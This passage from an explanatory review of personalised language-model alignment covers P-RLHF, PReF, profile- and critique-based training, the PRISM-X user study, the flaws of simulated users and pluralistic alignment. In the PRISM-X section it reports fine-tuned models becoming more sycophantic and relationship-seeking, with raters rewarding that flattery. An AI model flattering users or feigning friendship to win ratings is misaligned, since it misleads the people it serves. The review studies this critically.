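The first term is the ordinary DPO loss with the vectors of the person who made the choice. The second is the loss for the same choice with general vectors $e_0$, as if the person were unknown. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would leave the general vectors untrained, as setting it to 0 would the personal ones. Li and colleagues used 0.5.

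An unknown user is assigned $e_0$, so they get roughly the model that pooled training would have produced. If new users describe themselves in writing, the model also takes the description as input, but it has no personal weights for them until it has been trained on their choices.

The researchers tested whether P-RLHF can keep opposing tastes apart. They took ten annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries and replaced the real choices so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. With about 2,300 comparisons per person, P-RLHF predicted 91% of these annotators' choices, against 59% for ordinary DPO. For the three who preferred short summaries, P-RLHF predicted 94% and DPO 25%. For annotators outside the training data, both methods predicted about 55%.

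The trained model produced empty summaries for those three annotators. Li and colleagues count this as the correct result, because someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. It also shows how a model can exaggerate a preference if the data never shows the preference's limits. Ruth wants a one-sentence summary, and a few comparisons between one sentence and three words would have made that clear.

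The researchers also trained on PRISM, which has 1,500 real participants with about five conversations each. GPT-4o, playing the participants, preferred P-RLHF's answers to ordinary DPO's in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good methods would each have scored above 50%. In a later experiment, returning PRISM participants judged the method themselves.

### A few weights per person

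Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, leave the language model alone and personalise the reward. Their method, PReF, gives each output a short list of scores, $\phi(x,y)$, which are the same for everyone. Each person has one weight per score:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The dot means that each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

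$$P_i(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(w_i \cdot \big[\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose each answer is scored on brevity and formality. Answer 1 scores one point higher than answer 2 on brevity and one point lower on formality, so the difference is $(1, -1)$. Ruth cares about brevity and only a little about formality, so her weights are $(1, 0.2)$. A lawyer who likes long, formal answers has weights of $(-0.5, 1)$.

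$$\text{Ruth: } 1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 69\%$$

$$\text{Lawyer: } -0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = -1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 18\%$$

Ruth prefers answer 1 in 69% of cases and the lawyer prefers it in 18%, although each answer has the same score for both people.

One such choice reveals little about a new user. Someone with weights of $(1.8, 1)$ would also prefer answer 1 69% of the time, because the choice depends only on how much more a person values brevity than formality. Asking next about a pair that differs by $(1, 1)$, where one answer is both briefer and more formal, would help tell the two people apart, because Ruth would prefer that answer 77% of the time and the other person 94%.

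PReF picks its questions in this way. For a pair with difference $\delta$, its uncertainty is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top H^{-1} \delta}$$

where $H$ is a matrix that grows in the directions earlier questions have tested. After a question about $(1, -1)$, the most uncertain direction is $(1, 1)$. The program generates two answers that differ in that direction, asks the user to choose, and refits the weights. With questions chosen like this, 15 answers from a user were worth more than 40 answers to random questions. Once it has the weights, the program can have a language model write several candidates and return the one with the highest personal reward, without retraining the model.

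The scores themselves need much more data. PReF learns them from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of outputs, so different people have to judge the same pairs. PRISM doesn't have this overlap, so the researchers added judgements by language models playing users. All 84 users in their other dataset were simulated, with two traits each. Community Alignment has at least ten people per prompt, so it might supply overlap between real people.

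Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using scores learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit that volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, the choice was between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers didn't know that the purpose had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

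That is a good result for 15 answers and a set of scores learned without any real people. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, so the method probably suited some volunteers much better than others. The test also compared adapted answers only with GPT-4o's standard ones, and some of the adaptations may have been ones that nearly everyone would like. Showing each volunteer some answers adapted to a different volunteer would have distinguished these general improvements from adaptations to individual taste.

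### Profiles in words

Ruth would learn little about herself from a list of weights. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the profile in ordinary language instead. A language model summarises a WildChat user's preferences from their past conversations. In a sample of 5,000 users, it judged that 36% preferred concise answers, 50% preferred expansive ones and the rest had no clear preference.

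When a user replied to an answer with feedback, the model rewrote the answer accordingly. The researchers then used DPO to favour the rewrite $y^+$ over the original $y^-$, with the user's profile $p$ in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y^+ \mid x, p) - \rho(y^- \mid x, p)\big]\Big)$$

As before, $\rho$ is the log-ratio of new to old probability. With ILF, the comment "too long" makes summaries shorter for everyone, whereas here the same comment from someone whose profile mentions brevity teaches the shared model to be brief for people with such profiles.

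The model needed training to use the profiles well. An AI judge checked how often its answers suited a user's history better than ChatGPT's original answers did. Before training, adding a profile to the prompt raised the rate only from 38.2% to 39.8%. After training, adding a profile raised the rate from 54.6% to 62.5%, although the model then followed the request itself slightly less well.

The model's overall win rate rose by about 23 points when a filter removed bad feedback, but by only 2.5 without the filter. The filter dropped low-quality data and rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. Jin and colleagues count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as a kind of noise. A shared model should perhaps ignore such feedback, but a personal assistant may have the most to learn from it.

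Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, keep the user's past questions, typically about a hundred or more, instead of a summary. For each new question, the program adds the ten most relevant past ones to the prompt. During training, an AI critic also receives the user's detailed account of what they wanted to know. It critiques the model's answer, the model revises it, and the researchers train the model on the revision. They also train the critic, by sampling 16 critiques of an answer and keeping the one that leads to the best revision.

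Another model scored how well the final answers covered what each user had wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.469 for this method, 0.442 for training on a numerical reward and 0.416 with no personal information. A model given the history of a different, randomly chosen person scored 0.347, which is worse than with no history, but irrelevant text in a prompt can make answers worse whoever wrote it. Human judges preferred this method's answers to those of the best earlier method in 44% of comparisons, preferred the earlier method's answers in 23%, and called the rest ties.

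Some of the improvement is not specific to the individual user. In one published example, a user asks when turkey stock is done, and the AI critic's feedback is that the answer should include signs to look for and cooking times for different bones. Almost anyone who asked that question would want those details.

### What a critique adds to a choice

In the two-feature example, Ruth could make the second question unnecessary by writing "answer 2 is too long", which shows that she chose answer 1 for its brevity. In a critique, she can also mention something the scores leave out, such as wanting the date at the start. A model with only brevity and formality scores could not learn this from even a thousand comparisons, because no combination of the two represents it.

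Comparisons show how strong a preference is better than critiques do. Ruth's choices between shorter answers and more formal ones show how much formality she would give up for brevity, which a critique like "too long" doesn't. An assistant could use her critiques to decide which features to model and a few comparisons to set their weights.

A critique also gives more information than a profile. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants concise advice about a technical problem. One draft buries the solution in background, and another leaves out an essential step. The user's profile would list "concise" in both cases, but the first draft needs cutting and the second needs an addition.

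The method trains one adapter for each of a few common preferences. For single requests, these preferences are warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. The adapted model writes an answer, and an AI critic identifies what to change and what to keep. The adapter then learns by self-distillation from a frozen copy of the original model that receives the preference and the critique. If the critic accepts the answer, the adapter is not updated.

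Shen and colleagues measured what the critiques added by training other adapters the same way but showing the frozen copy only the description of the preference. An AI judge preferred the version with critiques 59.6% of the time for single requests and 56.2% for tutoring conversations, where simulated students' replies served as the feedback. The gain is moderate and might differ with human critics, who have their own habits and don't work from a written description of a preference.

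None of the adapters belongs to a particular user. A small classifier, the router, reads the current request or conversation and chooses which to use:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_k c_k\,\Delta W_k$$

$W_0$ is the original model's weights, $\Delta W_k$ is the change made by adapter $k$, and $c_k$ is that adapter's strength. For a request for a friendly, short answer, the strengths could be 0.75 for the warm and concise adapters and −0.25 for their opposites, impersonal and thorough. On such requests, the mixture beat the warm adapter alone 89% of the time and the concise adapter alone 72% of the time. The mixture of impersonal and concise did barely better than either adapter alone.

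A new user immediately gets the same service as anyone else. But the researchers rewrote the single requests so that each expressed a preference. The router has no memory of earlier conversations, so Ruth would have to mention brevity every time. Four adapters also couldn't represent a taste as specific as putting the date first.

### Data, storage and privacy

The amounts of feedback in the table are those used in the experiments, not strict minimums.

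| | Feedback from each person | What a new user gets | Stored for each person | Can the user read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output layers | Often over 1,000 labels | The existing annotators' vote | A small layer | No |
| Annotator vectors | About 24 to 2,400 labels | No benefit | A vector and label counts | No |
| Jury learning | About 20 ratings and a survey | The jury's verdict | A vector and survey answers | No, but the developer can inspect jurors |
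| P-RLHF | About 5 conversations to 2,300 comparisons | The general vectors | A few weights or vectors | Only a written self-description |
| PReF | 10 to 20 comparisons | Some questions to answer first | A few weights | Partly |
| Written profile or history | Past conversations or questions | Unpersonalised answers | Text | Yes |
| Shared adapters and a router | None in advance | The same as everyone | Nothing | By restating the preference |

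PReF's "partly" depends on whether its scores have meaningful names. The method doesn't name them, and many different sets of scores, each with its own weights, can produce the same predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the outputs with the highest and lowest values of each score and asked it for a label. Some of its labels, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", resembled the simulated users' traits. A user could adjust the weight with that label, but if the score also measured something else, the adjustment would have unintended effects.

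A written profile is the easiest to correct. If it wrongly says that Ruth likes detail, she can delete that line, and the next prompt won't include it. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people's corrections only sometimes made predictions more accurate, so an assistant should probably keep learning from Ruth's choices too.

A profile written as text is easy to correct, but it is also sensitive. It may include details from past conversations, such as an illness or a dispute at work, that anyone who obtains the file can read. Vectors are harder to read but not anonymous. When Deng and colleagues grouped the sentiment annotators by vectors derived from their labels, the groups differed in their typical demographics, even though the model had never received demographic information.

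Deleting someone's data is also easier in some designs than in others. A new PReF user's answers affect only that user's weights, so deleting the answers and the weights removes everything. In P-RLHF, each person's choices also train the shared vectors and the language model. If Ruth took part in the training and later left, the developer could delete her weights, but her taste for brevity would still have some influence on the answers other people get.

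## Do real people prefer a model fitted to them?

Per-person modelling needs extra data and creates privacy risks, so it should give users something that a good shared model doesn't. PReF's volunteers never compared their adapted answers with those of a model trained on pooled feedback. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran that comparison with 530 people.

### The PRISM participants return

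The experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest and gave written comments at the end.

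Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The pooled model was trained on everyone's ratings with ordinary DPO. The personal model was trained with P-RLHF, so it also had ten weights for each participant. The generic model was Llama as Meta released it. The prompted model had no extra training but was given a description of the participant. This description contained demographic details and, for some participants, also their stated preferences and a GPT-4o summary of their past conversations, choices and comments.

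In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, born in 52 countries, came back to try all four models. They talked about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing (which PRISM hadn't covered). Each time, they wrote one opening message, saw the four answers side by side without knowing which model wrote each, and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

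| | First choice | Rating against generic | Same, at equal length | Weekly price against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one, even on emotional wellbeing. But pooled training alone produced about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. Fitting the model to the individual added only 1.46 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. Single ratings typically differed from the statistical analysis's predictions by about 22 points, so few users would notice an improvement that small.

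The difference in first choices was similarly small. When people chose one of the two fine-tuned models, they picked the personal one 52.7% of the time. This lead was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.054), and neither was the difference in the models' chances of ranking first after the full conversation (p = 0.31).

Technical failures make the 1.46-point gap in ratings even less certain. Models sometimes produced an error message instead of an answer, the pooled model most often. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these errors statistically. When they instead dropped every round that contained one, the gap shrank to 0.68 points, although the personal model's lead in first choices stayed about the same.

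Participants were poor judges of whether a model had information about them. They rated the pooled model, which had no information about its user, as 5.5 points more personalised than the generic one, and the prompted model, which had their details, as 3.9 points less personalised. The answer they picked as most personalised was also their favourite 79% of the time. A user's feeling that an assistant understands them may therefore mean only that they like its answers.

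### Longer and more flattering answers

The system prompts asked all four models for about 50 words, but the fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, the generic model's 306 and the prompted model's 262. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the first choice by 1.57. At that rate, the prompted model's shorter answers would multiply its odds by

$$1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$$

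compared with the generic model. The actual figure was 0.80, so length accounts for nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices. These results say little about prompting with today's best models, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They used small open models and made no attempt to optimise the prompts.

Length also explains much of the fine-tuned models' success. The pooled model's odds of being the first choice were 1.31 times the generic model's, but only 1.02 times after the researchers adjusted for length. For the personal model, the ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.14. Adjusting for length also halved the gap in ratings between the personal and pooled models, to about 0.7 points. This last adjustment may go too far, because it uses the length of the whole conversation, and people talk longer with a model they like.

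Fine-tuning also changed the models' manner. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher on specificity (giving concrete answers tailored to the conversation). The prompted model scored lowest on all three traits, so the increases over the generic model alone must be smaller.

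Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of each of the three traits. At equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11 and each point of specificity with 4.88. Multiplying these by the differences between models gives about 1.1 points for sycophancy, 0.7 for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for specificity. These are correlations, so participants may have been responding to something else in the flattering answers. But they fit the explanation that people rate agreeable answers slightly higher and training then makes such answers more common.

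The pooled model also learned to flatter, as one would expect if most people like flattery, so per-person modelling isn't necessary for a model to learn this. Models can also become more sycophantic without fine-tuning. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed with users more when they had a memory profile of the user, although these profiles didn't have this effect on Llama 4 Scout.

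A few minutes of conversation can't show whether people would still like these traits after months of use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a profile based on a survey, and some knew nothing about the user. Repeated use affected how competent and useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. The chatbots personalised their answers through prompts, so fine-tuning might have a different effect. Still, the result suggests that without a control group, researchers could mistake the effect of growing familiarity for a benefit of personalisation.

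### Why was the personal model's lead so small?

People may want similar things from a short answer. Kirk and colleagues had thought that training one model on feedback from people with contradictory wishes might make it worse for each of them, but it didn't. They suggest that most users benefit from shared preferences. If so, a developer could serve people well with a single model, provided that its feedback givers were as varied as PRISM's.

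But participants may also have differed in ways that the personal model had too little data to learn. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the original ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features of an answer, especially length. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate an individual's weights well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

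A simple formula shows how both findings can be true. When data are scarce, the best estimate of a person's taste lies somewhere between the population's average and what that person's own feedback suggests:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,\big(\text{own feedback} - \text{average}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is how much tastes vary between people, and $s$ is the typical error in what one person's feedback suggests. If $s$ is twice $\tau$, the estimate moves only a fifth of the way from the average towards Ruth's own feedback, even if her tastes are unusual. If she gave four times as much feedback, $s$ would halve and the estimate would move halfway.

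The method may also have been too limited, since ten weights per person can capture little of a taste that few others share. A larger model might make better use of the same feedback.

The 50-word limit is another possible reason. PRISM's models had similar instructions in 2023, so participants never chose between a one-line answer and a full page. Participants differed most consistently on length, so the limit probably hid some of the differences that a personal model could have learned most easily.

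Participants' tastes could have changed in the two years between the studies. When they reread their old descriptions of how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences, and those who edited it mostly made small changes. That doesn't show they would still give the same ratings, since Chen and colleagues found that the priorities people stated in PRISM's survey were weak predictors of which concrete features they rewarded. The participants had also become much more experienced with language models, and the share who used them daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

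Finally, the pooled model may already personalise somewhat, because it can adapt to the topic and phrasing of a request. If people who ask about library notices tend to like short answers, it can learn to answer such requests briefly without knowing that Ruth sent them.

The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If the personal model's lead grew when participants gave more feedback, that would suggest the lead was small because there was too little data. As with PReF, giving some participants a model fitted to someone else would show whether the small lead came from a better fit or just from a slightly better training method.

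### Personal details that don't help

Many assistants personalise their answers by putting facts about the user into the prompt. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) examined each step of this approach in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using three hired annotators and real conversations from WildChat.

A model first inferred lasting facts about each user from past conversations. The share of these facts that annotators rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher than for facts inferred from synthetic conversations. The model had often generalised too far. For example, it concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French, and it attributed five years of marketing experience to someone who had only asked for a fictional cover letter.

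Next, annotators and five language models marked which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

In the last step, the five models wrote answers using only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, annotators rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3, and those by two open models averaged below 3.

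All the AI judges rated the personalised answers higher than the annotators did. Several open models favoured answers that mentioned a personal detail outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators barely cared. The best AI judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.37, but the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at just 0.325, so the judges' consistent overrating of personalisation is a clearer problem than their low correlation with the annotators.

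The annotators weren't the users, which limits what we can conclude from the 54.6%. They could tell that one translation request doesn't make someone a student of French, but not whether the user would have liked the answer. If they had seen a one-sentence summary written for Ruth, they might have found it no better than a longer one.

Reward models have a similar problem with personal details. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria no more than 75.9% of the time in any subject.

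In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, although Ma and colleagues present the result as a failure to recognise individual preferences. The models could do better than guessing only if the answer that met the criteria was also better in some general way. A score of 76% therefore suggests that many of the criteria were things most people asking the question would want, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge some overlap. Annotators' helpfulness scores also suggest this, averaging 4.9 or more out of 5 for answers that met the criteria and between 4.3 and 4.6 for the others.

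Adding the user's past questions made the reward models less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user would probably want, the reward models usually regained their accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. So a personal history may be useful, but only after the parts relevant to the request have been identified.

### Why simulated users mislead

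Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographic details, stated preferences and values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In another, it ranked the models after having its own conversations with them.

The researchers compared these rankings with the participants' own using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, so

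$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones average 0.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
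| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people were with themselves. It compares two answers from the same round, so the figure would probably have been lower if participants had ranked the models again on another day. Even so, the simulations fell far short of it.

The models' overall popularity with simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity among real users. But that correlation is based on only four models, and a simulator can achieve it using only what people generally like. In the report's formula, that is $q$, while a test of personalisation depends on $d_i$. Always naming the personal model as the favourite would have been right about a third of the time, and GPT-4o did no better after its own conversations.

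Simulated users also had biases that real ones didn't. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions as the best between 23% and 29% of the time. Simulated users wrote polished messages, recited details from their profiles and avoided sensitive subjects, such as abortion, that real participants raised.

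The simulated users were also much more agreeable than real people, which affected how much sycophancy was measured. With real people, flattery tended to escalate slightly, because a more flattering message from either side made the other's next message more flattering. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss the escalation.

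Simulators newer than GPT-4o may be more realistic, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar faults when it compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users were too cooperative and too positive, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones, so developers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

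These problems cast doubt on earlier results for personal assistants. Simulated PRISM participants preferred P-RLHF to ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of cases, counting ties as wins, but P-RLHF received only 52.7% of first choices among real participants. Win rates above 95%, like those of self-distillation with a simulated user, are even less likely to carry over to real people.

### Would critiques work better than ratings?

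PRISM-X trained its models on ratings. It used participants' written comments only in some versions of the prompted model, and only as summarized by GPT-4o. No study from 2026 seems to have trained a model on real users' critiques and then asked the same users to judge it.

Several studies have part of this design. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real users' replies but used simulated users to test personalisation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used real feedback to revise answers but did not train the model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used written critiques to train a small model to write short stories, but the critiques came from Claude Opus 4.1. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) used real people's emails and reviews, but a language model invented the requests and the feedback was artificial.

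Some evidence suggests that critiques would help. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Those who had asked for longer answers gave it more weight. The priorities participants stated in the survey did not predict this. Ruth's comment that one summary is "too long" may therefore predict what she will like next better than her survey rating of the importance of helpfulness.

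PRISM's comments have a median length of 25 words, and the dataset links each one to the participant who wrote it. Researchers could train one personal model on the ratings alone and another on the ratings and comments, then ask participants to compare them. They should let the models write longer answers this time, so people who want more or less detail can get it.

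## Whose peculiarities should count when people hold different values?

An experiment can show whether people prefer a model fitted to them, but not whose feedback should shape a model that many others also use. The answer depends partly on why the developer asked for feedback, and Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons.

### What are annotators for?

Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to outputs the designers don't have time to read. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave. How to treat Ruth's "too long" depends on which of these roles she has.

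A rater might mark down a summary for being too long. If her job is to apply the designers' judgement, all that matters is whether they would also have found it too long. If they wouldn't, her taste is an error, however consistent it is, and they can overrule her. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That screening may be one reason InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of new contractors almost as well as those of the contractors who supplied their training data.

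If Ruth is judging a fact, such as the date of the vote, and nobody agrees with her, she is usually wrong, but she may know something the others don't. The developer should look for people with expertise, and sometimes for a varied group, because people can often foresee harms to themselves that outsiders would miss. If the developer wants to know what a community thinks, Ruth's taste is part of what it needs to learn. If 30% of a representative sample shares her taste, that percentage is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it.

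If Ruth has authority, her preference for short summaries counts because it is hers, like a vote. She doesn't have to show that short summaries are better. But Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority over other people. A group gains it only if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to let them decide, which rules out contractors hired for agreeing with the designers.

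| Role | Whom to recruit | What a lasting difference is | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | An error | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | An error, or something the others missed | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Information about how views vary | Keep the percentages |
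| Authority | A random, representative sample | A vote | A fair rule, often majority vote |

The annotators' role also determines how to interpret low agreement. MultiPref's low kappa would be worrying if its annotators were standing in for designers or checking facts, but it would not be a fault in a poll. Coyne advises against using agreement to judge a poll's quality.

Developers often leave annotators to guess which role they have. InstructGPT's developers asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without specifying whose idea of harmless to apply. One annotator might follow company policy, another their own conscience, and a third what they thought most people would say. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, clearer instructions would remove some apparent differences in values.

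Coyne recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately. A developer needs evidence about facts to judge a medication dosage, and evidence about community standards to judge offensive language. Representative annotators should have authority on political controversies. Designers can decide the style, since a company has some right to decide how its own product talks. Ruth's comment on the date would therefore go to people checking facts, and her comment on the length to people applying the house style. Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each counts when the two conflict.

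These roles describe people who train a model for others. A user shaping her own assistant doesn't need to represent anybody, because her decision affects only her. Ruth can decide that her summaries will be one sentence long. But if she has the assistant write the library's public notices, her decisions also affect the people who have to read them.

### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to serve people whose values differ, without assuming one correct set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it. Ines wanted the summary to settle whether closing the library on Sundays is a good idea, and the three forms lead to quite different answers.

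An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer $y$ to a question $x$ is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window is then

$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

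and the model's response has to cover all of it. Ines would read that closing saves money, that some people can only visit on Sundays, and perhaps that the library could close on a quiet weekday instead.

To find the window of reasonable answers, a developer could survey people, group similar answers, ask others which ones are reasonable, and set a minimum level of support for including an answer. The developer can delete the names afterwards, but has to count people rather than comments, or one persistent critic could get a view over the threshold by repeating it. An unusual view then counts once enough people share it. If the threshold is too low, weak ideas get the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of the time did this badly.

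A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. Ines could ask it to answer as someone who puts access to public services before savings. Training and testing such a model requires feedback labelled by perspective, preferably from people who hold that perspective. A group label is enough for a group's perspective, but to represent Ines's own, the developer has to know which feedback is hers. Broad labels can produce stereotypes, and someone has to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

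A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\text{people}}(y \mid x)$$

If 55% of the town supported the closure, 55% of the model's answers would support it. This is useful for predicting survey results but less useful to Ines, who would get one answer drawn at random and might never learn that other answers exist.

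Matching a population requires a representative sample but no names. Checking the match requires at least group labels, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show with a small example. Two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model gets this backwards, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's percentages and the real ones:

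$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|P_{\text{model}}(y) - P_{\text{people}}(y)\big|$$

For the population as a whole, both the model and the people choose A half the time, so the distance is 0, but for each group it is 0.6. A developer who threw away the group labels would conclude that the model was perfect.

### Is a personal assistant pluralistic?

Researchers disagree about how to classify personalisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a kind of steering, in which the model is steered towards the user's own values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate topic, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

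The dispute affects how to judge Ines's assistant. A million assistants, each well fitted to its user, could satisfy a million people with different values, and none of those people would need to hear what the others think. That is a success if the goal is satisfaction. But if the goal is for people to see the range of opinion in their town, Ines's assistant could please her every day and still fail by never mentioning the residents who objected.

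Researchers have tested steering and matching much more than coverage. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that specified both what the model should do and which people's judgements defined success. Those 29 works tested 38 combinations of the two, of which 18 were about matching a distribution, 16 about steering and only 4 about presenting the range of views. None of those 4 looked at the range within a particular country or social group. The counts cover only works that met the review's search rules, but they suggest that a developer who promises "all sides" has little research to rely on, especially for disagreements within a minority.

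Methods for presenting several views are becoming simpler. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself. That should take less computing power to run, but without the community models it is presumably harder to trace a viewpoint to the people who hold it.

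Steering is also difficult to verify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models apply an organisation's policy when deciding on its behalf. In one domain, models were similarly accurate but varied widely in how closely their decision process followed the policy. A model can therefore give the answers someone wants without applying that person's values, and the difference may appear only in a case nobody tested.

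### The case for learning from each person

The simplest argument for following an individual's preferences is autonomy. If Ruth is the only reader of a summary, other people's preference for detail is no reason to make it longer. Sorensen and colleagues argue that serving diverse uses and values requires customisation, within limits set by the developer. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) similarly aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool.

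The argument is weaker when an assistant infers preferences that the user never expressed. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants and found more support for methods that ask people for judgements or stated preferences than for methods that draw on demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Critiques do well by this standard because users choose to give them, as Ruth did when she wrote "too long".

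A second argument for individual assistants is that they would help people whom a pool outvotes. Pooled rewards favour broadly acceptable answers, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so unusual wishes tend to lose. This isn't always unfair. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many questions and have other chances to be in the majority. Ruth might be outvoted on length but still get the tone she wants. But people who disagree with the majority on nearly everything will keep losing, and their own assistants would at least give them what they want in private.

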